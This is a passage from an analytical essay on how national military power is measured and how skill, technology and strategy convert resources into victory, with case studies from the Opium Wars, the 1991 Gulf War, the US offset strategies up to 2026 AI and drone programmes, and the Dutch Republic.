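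Nobody has accounts of these costs for most countries over two centuries, so Beckley used a stand-in:

net power ≈ GDP × GDP per person

GDP represents the size of the economy, and GDP per person is a rough guide to how much of it is left over. (An AI workforce would have upkeep too, in electricity and chips.)

Suppose state A has 400 million people and a GDP of $8 trillion, or $20,000 per person. State B has 50 million people and a GDP of $4 trillion, or $80,000 per person. A produces two-thirds of their combined output. On the net index, A scores 8 × 20 = 160 and B scores 4 × 80 = 320, so A has only one-third of their combined score.

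The index multiplies GDP by GDP per person, which gives GDP² / population, so it does not subtract anything despite its name. One odd result is that extra people raise a country's score only if they produce more than about half the national average. A country that annexed a province whose people produced 40 per cent of the average would lose power on this index, even if the province covered its own costs and sent recruits to the army.

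*Bread Before Guns or Butter* (Anders, Fariss and Markowitz, 2020) instead uses surplus domestic product, which is GDP minus the minimum a country needs to keep its population alive. If that minimum is $1,000 per person a year, state A must set aside $0.4 trillion and state B $0.05 trillion. That leaves A with $7.6 trillion and B with $3.95 trillion, so A has 66 per cent of the total, almost the same as its share of GDP. A is nearly twice as strong as B under this correction for the cost of people, but half as strong under the other.

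The two corrections are closer when one of the countries is very poor, as China was in the nineteenth century. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War (1839–42), and Britain and France defeated it again in the Second (1856–60). China had to cede Hong Kong, open ports to foreign merchants and pay indemnities, although its economy was much larger than Britain's. Beckley argues that China lost because its huge, poor population consumed most of what it produced and its rulers needed much of their army at home. From 1850 they were also fighting the Taiping rebellion, a civil war that killed many millions.

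The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for 1850, between the two wars, allow a rough check. In them, China's output was nearly four times Britain's (about $247 billion against $63 billion in 1990 prices), but Britain's income per person was nearly four times China's (about $2,330 against $600). These leads cancel out, so the two countries score about the same on Beckley's index. If we instead subtract $400 per person for subsistence, China has about $82 billion left and Britain about $52 billion.

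Both corrections remove most of China's lead, but neither would have predicted two British victories a long sea voyage from home. Steam gunboats and naval guns probably explain much of the rest of Britain's success, because they let a small force attack ports and rivers almost at will. Measures based only on output and population don't include these weapons.

### Beckley's tests

Beckley then checked how often each measure predicted the winner in a larger set of bilateral wars and militarised disputes. In a militarised dispute, states threaten, display or use force, usually without going to war.

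| Measure | Winner had the higher score: 54 bilateral wars | Winner had the higher score: 276 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per person | 78% | 70% |

All three measures pick the winner more often than a coin toss would, so they have some predictive value. GDP does about as well as CINC, despite CINC's six components and decades of data collection. This fits what Tellis and colleagues found when they reviewed earlier indices.

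Beckley's net index has the best record, but 54 wars is a small sample. The index was right about roughly four more wars than CINC. Even if the two measures disagreed about only four wars and the net index was right about all of them, chance could easily produce this gap, since four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. If the measures disagreed about more wars and each was right about some, the evidence is weaker still.

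The net index correctly predicted about 17 more of the 276 disputes than CINC did. That would be very strong evidence if the two indices disagreed about only 17 disputes. If they disagreed about 100, with the net index right in roughly 58 and CINC in 42, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Many disputes also involve the same pairs of countries, so the 276 disputes give less information than 276 unrelated ones would.

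Beckley also followed several long rivalries, including Japan's with China and Germany's with Russia before 1917, in which the richer country prevailed over the more populous one. These cases show how the costs of a large population can weaken a country, but there are only a handful, and Beckley chose them to illustrate the argument.

Beckley also reran 24 published studies that had used a standard measure of power, replacing it with the net index. The net index fit the data better in most of them, but in some, plain GDP did as well or better. If the advantage came from deducting costs, GDP should have done worse fairly consistently, since it deducts none. Part of the improvement may come from dropping CINC. The idea of net power is still sound, because a government cannot feed the same grain to both its peasants and its navy, but there is less evidence for this particular formula.

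### Why another test found CINC almost useless

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the CINC capability ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end. This need not contradict Beckley's 64 per cent, because Beckley's percentages are only about who won, while Carroll and Kenkel also had to predict stalemates, the most common outcome.

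If 80 of 100 disputes end in stalemate, someone who predicts a stalemate every time will be right 80 times. A measure that picks the winner in 64 per cent of the other 20 cannot beat that record unless it also identifies which 20 they will be. The capability ratio is therefore some help in predicting who would win but very little in predicting whether anyone will, and a government deciding whether to start a dispute needs to know both.

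Carroll and Kenkel then built a better measure from the same data. They trained several machine-learning models on the six components of CINC for both countries in each past dispute, then combined the models' predictions into an ensemble. CINC always weights steel and soldiers equally, but the trained models weight each component by how much it mattered in past disputes, so steel can count for less, or count only when a country also has soldiers to equip. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score estimates how likely each side would be to win if the two countries fought. It predicted outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio.

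The DOE score's tenfold improvement starts from almost nothing, and the score still leaves many disputes unexplained. But the improvement required no new information about generals, morale or strategy. Some of what CINC fails to explain therefore results from how it adds up its components, so leadership can't account for all of it.

The choice of measure can also change what researchers conclude about war. Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis of Reed and colleagues (2008) with DOE scores and found, contrary to the original analysis, that conflict was always most likely when the state that gained least from existing arrangements was much stronger than the other. In 18 further replications, DOE scores usually improved both the fit to the data and the predictions for cases not used to fit the models. Predicting those cases is the harder test, because a flexible model can fit the cases it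 was built on closely by matching random variation in them.

By contrast, the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* finds that CINC, surplus domestic product and DOE scores are all strongly correlated, so swapping one for another will seldom make a massive difference. This can be true across all pairs of countries, since any sensible measure ranks the United States above Belize. But the measures disagree mainly about countries closer in power, where a prediction would be most useful.

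### Counting weapons

Economic measures indicate what a country could build, which may differ a good deal from what its army has. Mark Souva's *Material Military Power* (2023) therefore scores states from 1865 to 2019 on their military equipment and its technological level, whereas CINC combines existing forces and the resources for building them in a single index.

A country's share of world military spending can differ greatly from its share of military capability. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes a similar measure, the Military Equipment Index, which is a weighted count of each country's medium and heavy equipment. In 2015 Russia accounted for 4 per cent of the world's military spending but 9.1 per cent of its military capability on this index. Saudi Arabia accounted for over 5 per cent of spending but only about 1 per cent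 of capability.

Comparing spending with equipment doesn't establish that Russia converts money into force much better than Saudi Arabia does. Spending is what a country pays in one year, while equipment accumulates over decades, and Russia had inherited most of the Soviet Union's. A dollar also buys more in Russia, where soldiers and tanks cost less. Moreover, equipment counts still measure only resources. Russia had many times more tanks than Ukraine in 2022, and its army still failed to take Kyiv. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) sets out the argument of the military analyst Stephen Biddle, who distinguishes numbers and technology from force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has.

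### How the weak win

Some wars are so lopsided that no reasonable correction to the index would change which side was stronger. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) collects these wars. It measures a side's material power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. It then halves the stronger side's total, because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and keeps the wars in which that side still had at least five times its opponent's power.

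The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars between 1800 and 1998. Its share of victories rose over time, reaching more than half in the last of the four fifty-year periods (Arreguín-Toft, 2007, *How a superpower can end up losing to the little guys*).

He explains this by the strategies each side chooses. The strong side can attack directly, by trying to destroy the enemy's forces, or use what he calls barbarism, which includes deliberate violence against civilians. The weak side can defend directly, with its army, or fight as guerrillas. When both sides take a direct approach, or both take an indirect one (barbarism against guerrillas), the strong side can use its advantage and usually wins quickly. When the strong side attacks guerrillas directly, it finds few forces to destroy, and the war drags on. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences notes that wars with mismatched strategies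 lasted significantly longer in his data.

The American war in Afghanistan fits this pattern well. In 2001 the Taliban tried to hold ground against American special forces and their Afghan allies, and lost within weeks. They then turned to guerrilla war and retook Kabul in 2021. Iraq fits less well. Arreguín-Toft predicted in 2007 that the insurgents would probably win. They inflicted heavy losses and helped turn American opinion against the war, but they did not overthrow the government in Baghdad.

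His later book gives figures for 173 wars up to 2003. A reading note from the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the table. The strong side won 76.8 per cent of the 151 wars in which the approaches matched, while the weak side won 63.6 per cent of the 22 in which they differed. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 22 wars in the second group, the weak side's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 43 to 80 per cent.

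The percentages in the same table work out at 35 weak-side victories in matched wars and 14 in mismatched ones, so about seven in ten of these victories came in wars where the theory favoured the strong side. If the weak had won mismatched wars only as often as matched ones, they would have won about 40 of the 173 wars instead of 49. A mismatch in strategy seems to matter a great deal when it occurs, but it was too rare to account for most upsets.

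Some of the other cases may be measurement errors. Population multiplied by soldiers is a very crude gross measure. In 1839 China had about fifteen times Britain's population and an army several times as large, so by this measure Britain was the weaker side in the First Opium War, which it won. Measurement error cannot explain the recent cases, in which the losers were mostly rich industrial states. A net measure would make the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan or the American defeat in Vietnam more surprising.

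### Strategy or resolve

Arreguín-Toft presents his theory as an improvement on Mack's, which holds that strong states lose small wars because they have less at stake. He objects that strong states often convince themselves that a great deal is at stake. Britain, for example, fought two small Boer republics in 1899 because it believed that it needed India to keep its empire, the Cape to protect the route to India, and control over the republics to hold the Cape. He adds that Mack does not explain why some of these wars end quickly, or why weak sides have won increasingly often even though the imbalance of power has stayed the same.

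Other scholars explain the trend differently. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites Gil Merom's argument that democracies lose such wars because their publics will not accept the casualties. Other possible causes are the spread of nationalism and the spread of modern small arms after 1945.

These explanations are hard to separate because combatants choose their own strategies. A guerrilla war needs difficult terrain or a population willing to hide fighters, and it exposes that population to reprisals. Arreguín-Toft describes it as giving up the protection of civilians to gain time. A people that cares little about the outcome is unlikely to accept that exchange. The choice to fight as guerrillas may therefore reflect high resolve, in which case a table of strategies partly measures resolve, the factor Mack emphasized.

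For the same reason, it is doubtful how much of the effect of strategy counts as skill. Once Mao had won in China, any rebel leader could read how to do it. American commanders in Vietnam had an army trained and equipped for large battles on open ground, and a clever plan would not have retrained and re-equipped it within a year. They also had options they would not use. Arreguín-Toft notes that McNamara concluded in 1967 that pushing North Vietnam to its breaking point would have meant virtual genocide. A government that rejects that course has decided that victory doesn't justify the killing, and better strategic thinking would not necessarily change its mind.

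### The contests that never became wars

All these studies look at conflicts that happened, which are an unrepresentative sample of disagreements between states. A weak government that expects to lose often gives way before a conflict starts. Suppose there are 100 disagreements between strong and weak states. The weak side yields at once in 60, and the other 40 lead to war, of which the strong side wins 28. The strong side then wins 70 per cent of the wars but gets its way in 88 per cent of the disagreements. Tests on wars alone can therefore make resources look less important than they are.

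Weak states that fight probably differ from those that yield. They may have mountains, a patron who sends weapons, or a cause their people will die for. An index that leaves out these advantages will be especially bad at predicting who wins wars, because the advantages are part of why the wars happened. Other weak states fight because they overestimate their own strength, and their defeats make the index look more accurate.

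*The Balance of Power and War* uses CINC to try to predict which pairs of countries fight in the first place, with data from 1816 to 2014. In its first analysis, the stronger country in a pair was somewhat more likely to start a confrontation. The estimated coefficient on the logarithm of the power ratio is 0.084, so a tenfold advantage multiplies the odds of starting one by 10^0.084, or about 1.2. Being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23.

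The chapter then considers only whether a confrontation occurred, regardless of who started it, and finds that a larger imbalance makes conflict less likely. These results seem to conflict, and the chapter does not resolve this, but both could be true if fights are most common between countries of similar strength and the slightly stronger one usually starts them. Either way, power has a negligible effect on the predicted chance of conflict in a given year.

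This result is weak support for using CINC to forecast wars, but we can infer little from it about whether power matters, because a country that always gets what it wants by hinting at force may never appear in the data.

### What accounts for the upsets

By the best of Beckley's three measures, the weaker side won 22 per cent of the wars, or about 12 out of 54. These figures are not evidence that skill decided those wars, or that an actor with much more skill could win many others like them.

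Luck alone could explain all 12 upsets. If the net index measured power perfectly and the stronger side had a 78 per cent chance of winning each war, the index's predictions would still be right only about 78 per cent of the time. Storms, illness and the death of a commander do affect wars, so luck surely explains some share of the upsets. Nobody can observe that share directly, because a war can't be rerun under the same conditions.

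Mismeasurement certainly explains some upsets. The typo in Russia's score is a small example, and the improvement Carroll and Kenkel got from the same data is a large one. Every index also leaves out allies, distance and terrain, which are material factors unrelated to skill. Resolve probably explains more of the upsets, especially in wars where only one side was fighting for its survival. The share left for skill to explain could be most of the upsets or hardly any.

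Skill may also help explain the wars that the index gets right. Income per person is high where people are well educated, firms are well run and officials can collect taxes. Such places also tend to produce competent officers and reliable supply. When Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person, he may be deducting the cost of a poor population, as he intends, or adding a rough measure of how well a society organises itself. Surplus domestic product could help distinguish between these explanations, since it deducts subsistence without giving further credit for wealth. If it predicted wars as well as Beckley's index does, that would favour his explanation, whereas a clearly worse result would make competence the better guess.

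Learned weights raise the same difficulty. In the DOE models, high energy use per soldier may predict victory. That could be because energy moves armies, or because badly governed countries rarely have much of it. The prediction is equally good either way, but only the first explanation is about material power.

Researchers could make progress by scoring skill before the fighting starts, for example from the results of military exercises or from how officers earn promotion, and then checking whether it improves the predictions. These tests would still compare only human generals, so the results, like the Swedish data on conscripts, would not set an upper limit on what a far more capable strategist could do. They would also miss the contribution of an adviser who persuaded a government to settle a dispute on good terms or stay out of a losing war, because data on wars won do not include wars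 that were avoided.

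## Case histories: the three US offset strategies

Indices of national power leave out most of what an army knows how to do, so we can learn little from them about how a lead in technology or skill becomes a victory. Case histories can follow one such lead from the laboratory to the battlefield. Since the Second World War, the United States has tried three times to make up for an opponent's larger forces with better technology, which American planners call an offset strategy.

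Officials grouped the three offset strategies together to argue for the third. In a 2014 speech, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work cited the nuclear weapons of the 1950s and the precision weapons of the 1970s as precedents for a new programme, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two earlier cases are therefore ones that a supporter of the new programme regarded as successes, and all three come from the country with the world's largest economy.

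### Nuclear weapons under Eisenhower

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, the Soviet Union and its allies had more troops in Europe than Western governments were willing to pay to match. His administration examined three courses of action in an exercise called Project Solarium, which became the basis of the New Look strategy, according to *The Third Offset Strategy* (Kantz 2016).

The New Look relied on nuclear weapons and the bombers and missiles to deliver them. If the West could answer an invasion with nuclear strikes, a few dozen extra Soviet divisions would be worth much less. Funding shifted from the army to the air force, and the army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to under 900,000 in 1960. The army also reorganised its divisions to fight on a nuclear battlefield, but abandoned the new design within a few years.

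The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe, which was the result Eisenhower wanted. Nobody knows how much the strategy contributed, because Soviet leaders might not have invaded anyway. The nuclear threat also had a narrow scope. It did not stop Soviet troops from crushing an uprising in Hungary in 1956, because Washington was not going to start a nuclear war on the Hungarians' behalf.

The Soviet Union tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1955 and an intercontinental missile in 1957. The United States still had many more warheads for most of the 1960s, but that lead lost much of its value once a Soviet reply could destroy even a few American cities. After that, an American threat to use nuclear weapons first was hard to believe. In 1961, eight years after the New Look began, the Kennedy administration started to put more emphasis on conventional forces.

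### Precision weapons, sensors and stealth

Once each side could devastate the other with nuclear weapons, the larger tank armies of the Soviet Union and its allies mattered again. In the 1970s Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, sought to offset them with better conventional weapons. His strategy combined microelectronics, new sensors, precision weapons, the networks that connected them, and stealth, which makes aircraft hard for radar to detect.

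Small Wars Journal describes Assault Breaker, a research programme that tried to combine several of these technologies into one system. NATO expected Soviet forces to attack in successive waves. Long-range sensors would find all the waves as they formed up and track them as they advanced. Command posts would turn the sensor data into targets and send them directly to missile and aircraft units. Their guided weapons would, in theory, be as accurate at maximum range as against a target in plain view, so NATO could destroy the later waves before they reached the front. The complete system never entered service, but some of its parts did, including a radar aircraft that tracked Iraqi vehicles in 1991.

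The army needed a new way of fighting to go with the new weapons. In 1982 it adopted AirLand Battle, a doctrine in which the army and air force would together attack the enemy's front and rear at the same time. War on the Rocks treats this doctrine and Assault Breaker as linked parts of the Cold War offset. The army had also replaced conscripts with volunteers, and it set up the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, where visiting units fought mock battles against a resident force that played the Soviet side.

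The United States ended up using these preparations against Iraq, not against a Soviet attack. Saddam Hussein's army occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and in early 1991 an American-led coalition drove it out with a six-week air campaign followed by about four days of ground fighting.

### The dispute over 1991

The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops in the 1991 Gulf War, or fewer than one in 3,000. That loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France in 1939–40, according to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996). The best published forecast had overestimated casualties threefold, and most were wrong by a factor of more than ten. VII Corps, which made the main attack on Iraq's elite Republican Guard, had well over 100,000 soldiers and lost 47, so the coalition's low loss rate does not simply reflect a large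 number of troops in the rear.

Most observers concluded that technology had become decisive, according to a paper from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. Biddle found two facts that did not fit this conclusion. US Marines lost fewer tanks than the army, although they attacked with 1960s tanks that lacked the army's thermal sights and advanced armour. At the National Training Center, army units with the newest American tanks almost always lost to a resident force that simulated Soviet-made tanks.

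Other analysts gave more weight to Iraqi failings. Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy*, complained that American military analysts tended to ignore the enemy, and he doubted that the Iraqis had put up much resistance. Many conscripts near the border did surrender. But about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and by Biddle's conservative count at least 600 of their crews fought back. Israel in 1967 and Britain in the Falklands in 1982 also fought much less skilled opponents, yet their loss rates were at least ten times the coalition's.

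Biddle argues that new technology and the gap in skill magnified each other's effects. Advanced weapons made mistakes more dangerous, and the Iraqis made many. Two mattered greatly in a battle on 26 February 1991 near a map line called 73 Easting. Republican Guard crews had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. American gunners could see the piles from thousands of metres away and shoot straight through them. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. Many crews were probably outside their tanks when the attack began, because weeks of bombing had taught them to shelter elsewhere. One American troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, destroyed 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes.

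Researchers had recorded this battle in enough detail to simulate it on a computer under different conditions. Biddle varied the technology and the mistakes separately in these simulations.

| American technology | Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor | None | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Poor | Given | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | Good | None | 5 |
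| As in the real battle | Good | Given | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor | None | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor | Given | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor | None | 40 |

Correcting both mistakes raised American losses from 2 vehicles to almost 50, more than 70 per cent of the force. If the effects of the two mistakes had simply added up, losses would have risen to only about 5. American weapons let the attackers exploit either mistake, so only a defence that made neither could do great damage. The attackers also had to be skilled. When Biddle kept both Iraqi mistakes and all the American technology but strung out the American formation, as a poorly trained unit might, the Americans lost more than 25 vehicles.

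Biddle describes technology as a wedge that widens the gap in battlefield performance between skilled and unskilled armies but makes much less difference between two skilled ones. On this view, the value of a better weapon depends on the opponent's skill, so no single multiplier of the kind Cline used can represent it.

Several analysts disagreed. Daryl Press argued that either better technology or greater skill would have been enough. He pointed to Burqan, where Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, and to Wadi al-Batin, where he said Iraqi shells could not penetrate the newest American tanks even at very close range. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that the Marines at Burqan were mainly defending, which is easier than attacking a prepared position. At Wadi al-Batin, he added, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11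 hits at point-blank range but still destroyed four of the newest American tanks.

Press and Biddle disagree partly because Press wanted to explain a lopsided victory, while Biddle wanted to explain the coalition's unprecedentedly low losses. The coalition might well have won with only one of its two advantages, as Press thought, but Biddle gives better reasons to think it needed both to lose so few soldiers.

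Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited the coalition's better awareness of the battlefield. They also accused Biddle of neglecting air power and of relying on a simulation of one short battle. Biddle answered that he had counted air power among the technologies that mattered, and that Iraqi troops had fought about as badly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air. The simulation took up only about eight of his article's 40 pages.

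The objection to the simulation still has some force. Its starting case matches the real battle, but nobody can check the other runs because those battles never took place. The simulated Iraqis also performed as well as Americans in everything except the mistakes under study. A real Iraqi brigade that had merely dug better holes and posted better lookouts would probably have destroyed far fewer than 50 vehicles.

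Biddle later developed this argument into a general theory in *Military Power*, which the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* summarises. The theory holds that force employment matters more than technology or numbers. Force employment includes whether defenders hide and dig in and whether tanks, infantry and artillery support one another. Tellis and colleagues would place most of this under conversion capability. Observers of another country's war can easily overlook these factors. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military writers concluded from the 1991 war that their services had to fight jointly and with better technology, but paid much less attention to the coalition's superior training.

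### Why the same lead bought less in Iraq and Afghanistan

In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in three weeks. Fewer than 150 American troops died before President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May, and more than 4,000 died in the years of occupation that followed. The army, the country and most of the technology were the same, but the opponent's methods and the American aim had changed.

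A precision weapon needs a target that someone can identify. A tank behind a pile of sand in an empty desert is easy to pick out, but a man who buries a bomb beside a road at night and then goes home usually isn't. The insurgents could not hold ground against an armoured brigade, but they stayed hidden and so avoided the most damaging mistake Saddam's army had made.

In 1991 the coalition wanted the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and could achieve this by destroying it. After 2001 the United States wanted governments in Kabul and Baghdad that could survive without American troops. Daniels and Chang cite the change in adversary from Soviet forces to insurgents as evidence that power is not fungible. *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs, 2023) argues that the Taliban survived because competing US interests kept the United States from finishing them off inside Pakistan. Decades of assistance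 and billions of dollars in equipment and training also failed to give the Afghan government an army that could hold the country. More accurate missiles would not have solved either problem, much as more bombing could not produce a lasting government in Saigon.

The lead over conventional armies lasted longer. Russia and China began adapting their forces after 1991, and China's anti-ship missiles now largely cancel the advantage of American aircraft carriers within 600 kilometres of its coast, according to Steinback and Childs. In September 2014, 23 years after the Gulf War, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered work on a new offset. The lead may have lasted so long partly because the Soviet Union, the rival best placed to catch up, had collapsed.

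### Autonomy and AI since 2014

The third offset strategy responded to rivals' growing number of missiles, which could keep American ships and aircraft at a distance. Martinage (2014), a former Pentagon official, recommended exploiting American strengths in unmanned systems and automation, long-range stealth aircraft, submarine warfare and the engineering of complex systems. The Pentagon focused increasingly on autonomy and AI.

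Its most widely used product so far is Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to recognise objects in drone video. The current Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up target selection. In 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract to extend it to thousands of users at five of its major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began, according to officials quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October the Marine Corps made it available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

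Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. By that measure, AI has become a usable military instrument. But Stanley did not estimate how many targets the military would have struck without Maven. Like McNamara's body counts in Vietnam, the target count also leaves out how the other side responded.

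Stanley was more worried about supplies. He said the Pentagon had underestimated how long past wars would last, and questioned whether its supply chains could support the same pace for months or years. James Mazol, a senior research official, named computing power as one of the biggest challenges, because the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. Faster targeting had moved the bottleneck to supplies and computing power.

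Replicator, a programme announced in August 2023, shows how hard it is to turn a technology into large numbers of weapons. It was meant to overcome China's advantage in "more ships, more missiles, more forces", in the words of Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary. The Pentagon promised thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, cites a former defence official who said the programme had fielded only hundreds by then. It adds that the Pentagon often struggles to get from a prototype to a weapon in use, and that some potential suppliers found the Pentagon's approach disorganised. By contrast, observers estimated that Ukraine was using up to 10,000 cheap systems a month.

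The main reorganisation came only in June 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put drone and autonomy programmes, except the largest existing ones, under a single manager with authority over budgets, contracts and technical standards. In his order, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Hegseth concedes that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale" and that its adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year. The Pentagon also plans to open an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

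The manager's office delivered more than 25,000 systems to the command responsible for the Middle East in 2026, at a cost of about $782 million, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). More than nine-tenths were defences against drones. The rest were about 1,300 one-way attack drones and just over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. These totals do not show how many of the machines can operate without a human pilot.

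So far, the United States has spent much of this effort defending itself against another country's cheap weapons. Iran's mass-produced Shahed drones cost far less than the missiles that American forces had been using to shoot them down. DefenseScoop reports that early in the war the army bought 13,000 cheaper interceptors at about $15,000 each, which still comes to about $195 million. The air force also lost dozens of its large Reaper drones to Iran and now wants a cheaper replacement in large numbers (DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026)).

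The United States plans to buy many more drones than it has received. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked companies whether they could quickly make about 300,000 cheap drones (Lopez, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, 2025). By September 2026 it planned to buy about 60,000 from the winners of its second drone competition (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). The air force wants 500 uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters, but not until 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). Hegseth has asked for $50 billion to expand drone production (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026).

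It is too early to say whether this lead exists, let alone how long it will last. The United States started behind in cheap drones. Maven may be better than anything America's rivals have, but American officials compare it with their own older systems. Stanley, for instance, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

### From better weapons to better minds

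These histories are about superior technology, but humans of roughly equal ability did the planning on both sides. Soviet scientists built a hydrogen bomb within a few years of the Americans. The United States was ahead in the 1980s because it had a stronger electronics industry and more money, and there is no reason to think its generals were far more intelligent. The cases therefore cannot show what would happen if one side could plan much better than any human.

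If, as Biddle's findings suggest, advanced weapons mainly increase the losses of forces that make mistakes, such a planner could win battles with very few losses by making very few mistakes and noticing nearly all of the enemy's. It would gain much less against an opponent who also made few mistakes.

But the mistakes at 73 Easting were easy to avoid in principle. Western armies had used forward outposts to warn their main forces since at least the First World War, and a one-word radio message would have been enough. The Iraqi army lacked training and discipline. Even if a brilliant adviser in Baghdad had explained all this to Saddam, Saddam would still have had to get thousands of men to dig in.

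An AI that drove the tanks itself would avoid that problem, because every copy would have the same skill from its first day. A state could then produce skill along with its weapons, and the gap between it and its rivals might open very quickly. The gap might also close quickly, because a rival that stole the software would get the skill with it, whereas Iraq could not have stolen the years of practice behind an American tank crew.

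## Case histories: states that gained power with few resources

The United States had the world's largest economy when it pursued its offset strategies. If organisation and skill can make up for missing resources, the effect should be easier to see in states that started with much less. The Dutch Republic, Prussia, Japan and Singapore all became stronger or safer than their size suggested. The population figures below are rough, especially the earlier ones.

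| State | People | Main rival or threat | Rival's people | What made up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic, 1650 | 1.9 million | France | 20 million | Public credit and shipping |
| Prussia, 1740 | 2.3 million | Austria | 15 million | Conscription, later a general staff |
| Japan, 1904 | 46 million | Russia | 140 million | State-led adoption of foreign technology |
| Singapore, 1965 | 1.9 million | Indonesia | 100 million | Administration and a position on a trade route |

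### A state's own power and borrowed power

Some of this strength came from abroad. In *Small states, great power?*, Long (2017) calls a state small only in relation to a particular stronger one, and separates three kinds of power that small states rely on. Particular-intrinsic power comes from something the state has and can grant or withhold, such as natural gas or a canal. Derivative power comes from a relationship with a great power, which the small state persuades or pressures to act on its behalf. Collective power comes from ties with other lesser states, through institutions or temporary coalitions.

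Each source of a small state's power has limits. A resource of its own mostly gives it influence over matters connected with that resource. Derivative power, which comes from its relationship with a great power, can be very large, because a small change in a great power's aid may decide a poor country's war. But the small state gives up some control over the outcome, and its influence is hard to prove, since a researcher must show that the great power would not have acted anyway. Coalitions seldom move a great power on something it cares about deeply. They do better inside institutions with binding rules, which can help even a state acting alone. Antigua and Barbuda, for example, won a case against the United States at every level of the World Trade Organization.

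Long counts a strategic location as particular-intrinsic, while noting that it can harm a state as well as help it. A state owns its harbour, but most of the harbour's value depends on other countries' ships, so location is partly borrowed too.

### The Dutch Republic

The Dutch Republic was a federation of seven provinces that broke away from Spain in the late sixteenth century. Gelderblom's *The Political Economy of the Dutch Republic* attributes the republic's military strength to large-scale borrowing from merchants, manufacturers and officials. Taxes on land and everyday goods paid the interest.

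In the first years of the Dutch Revolt, Holland, the richest province, paid interest of 30 or 40 per cent. Gelderblom and Jonker (2011), in *Public Finance and Economic Growth*, show its borrowing rate falling from 12 per cent in 1590 to 6.25 per cent in 1608 and 4 per cent in 1655. By 1648 the province owed 125.5 million guilders, and interest of about 7 million a year took 60 per cent of its revenue. At the 1590 rate, the same debt would have cost about 15 million a year, more than Holland's entire revenue. Spain had far more people and the silver of the Americas, but suspended payments to its lenders five times between 1575 and 1647.

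Lenders had reasons to trust Holland. Its cities voted on wars, taxes and loans through the provincial assembly, so lenders had some say over how the province spent their money. Most of the debt was in short-term bills that holders could cash at a tax office, but few did. When the assembly was planning to cut the interest rate in 1640, it judged that 800,000 guilders would be enough to repay everyone who objected, out of a total debt of about 94 million.

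Good institutions only partly explain the low interest rates. Gelderblom and Jonker argue that rates fell so low because the Dutch had more savings than private business could use. Between 1621 and 1648 the debt grew by about as much as Holland paid out in interest, so investors were lending their interest back. The Republic was short of land and people, and much of its wealth came from shipping. The Dutch built a cheap cargo vessel that needed a small crew, and by common estimates their merchant fleet became larger than those of England, France and Spain combined.

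The Spanish Netherlands, roughly today's Belgium, are a useful comparison because they had about as many people as the Dutch Republic and began with similar institutions. Gelderblom and Jonker report in *Alba's Irony* that Amsterdam passed 60 per cent of its revenue to its province, while Antwerp passed on 9 per cent. The south stayed weak, but its cities had also lost trade to the Dutch blockade of Antwerp, so part of the north's advantage came at the south's expense. Gelderblom and Jonker conclude that the north's economic growth mattered most.

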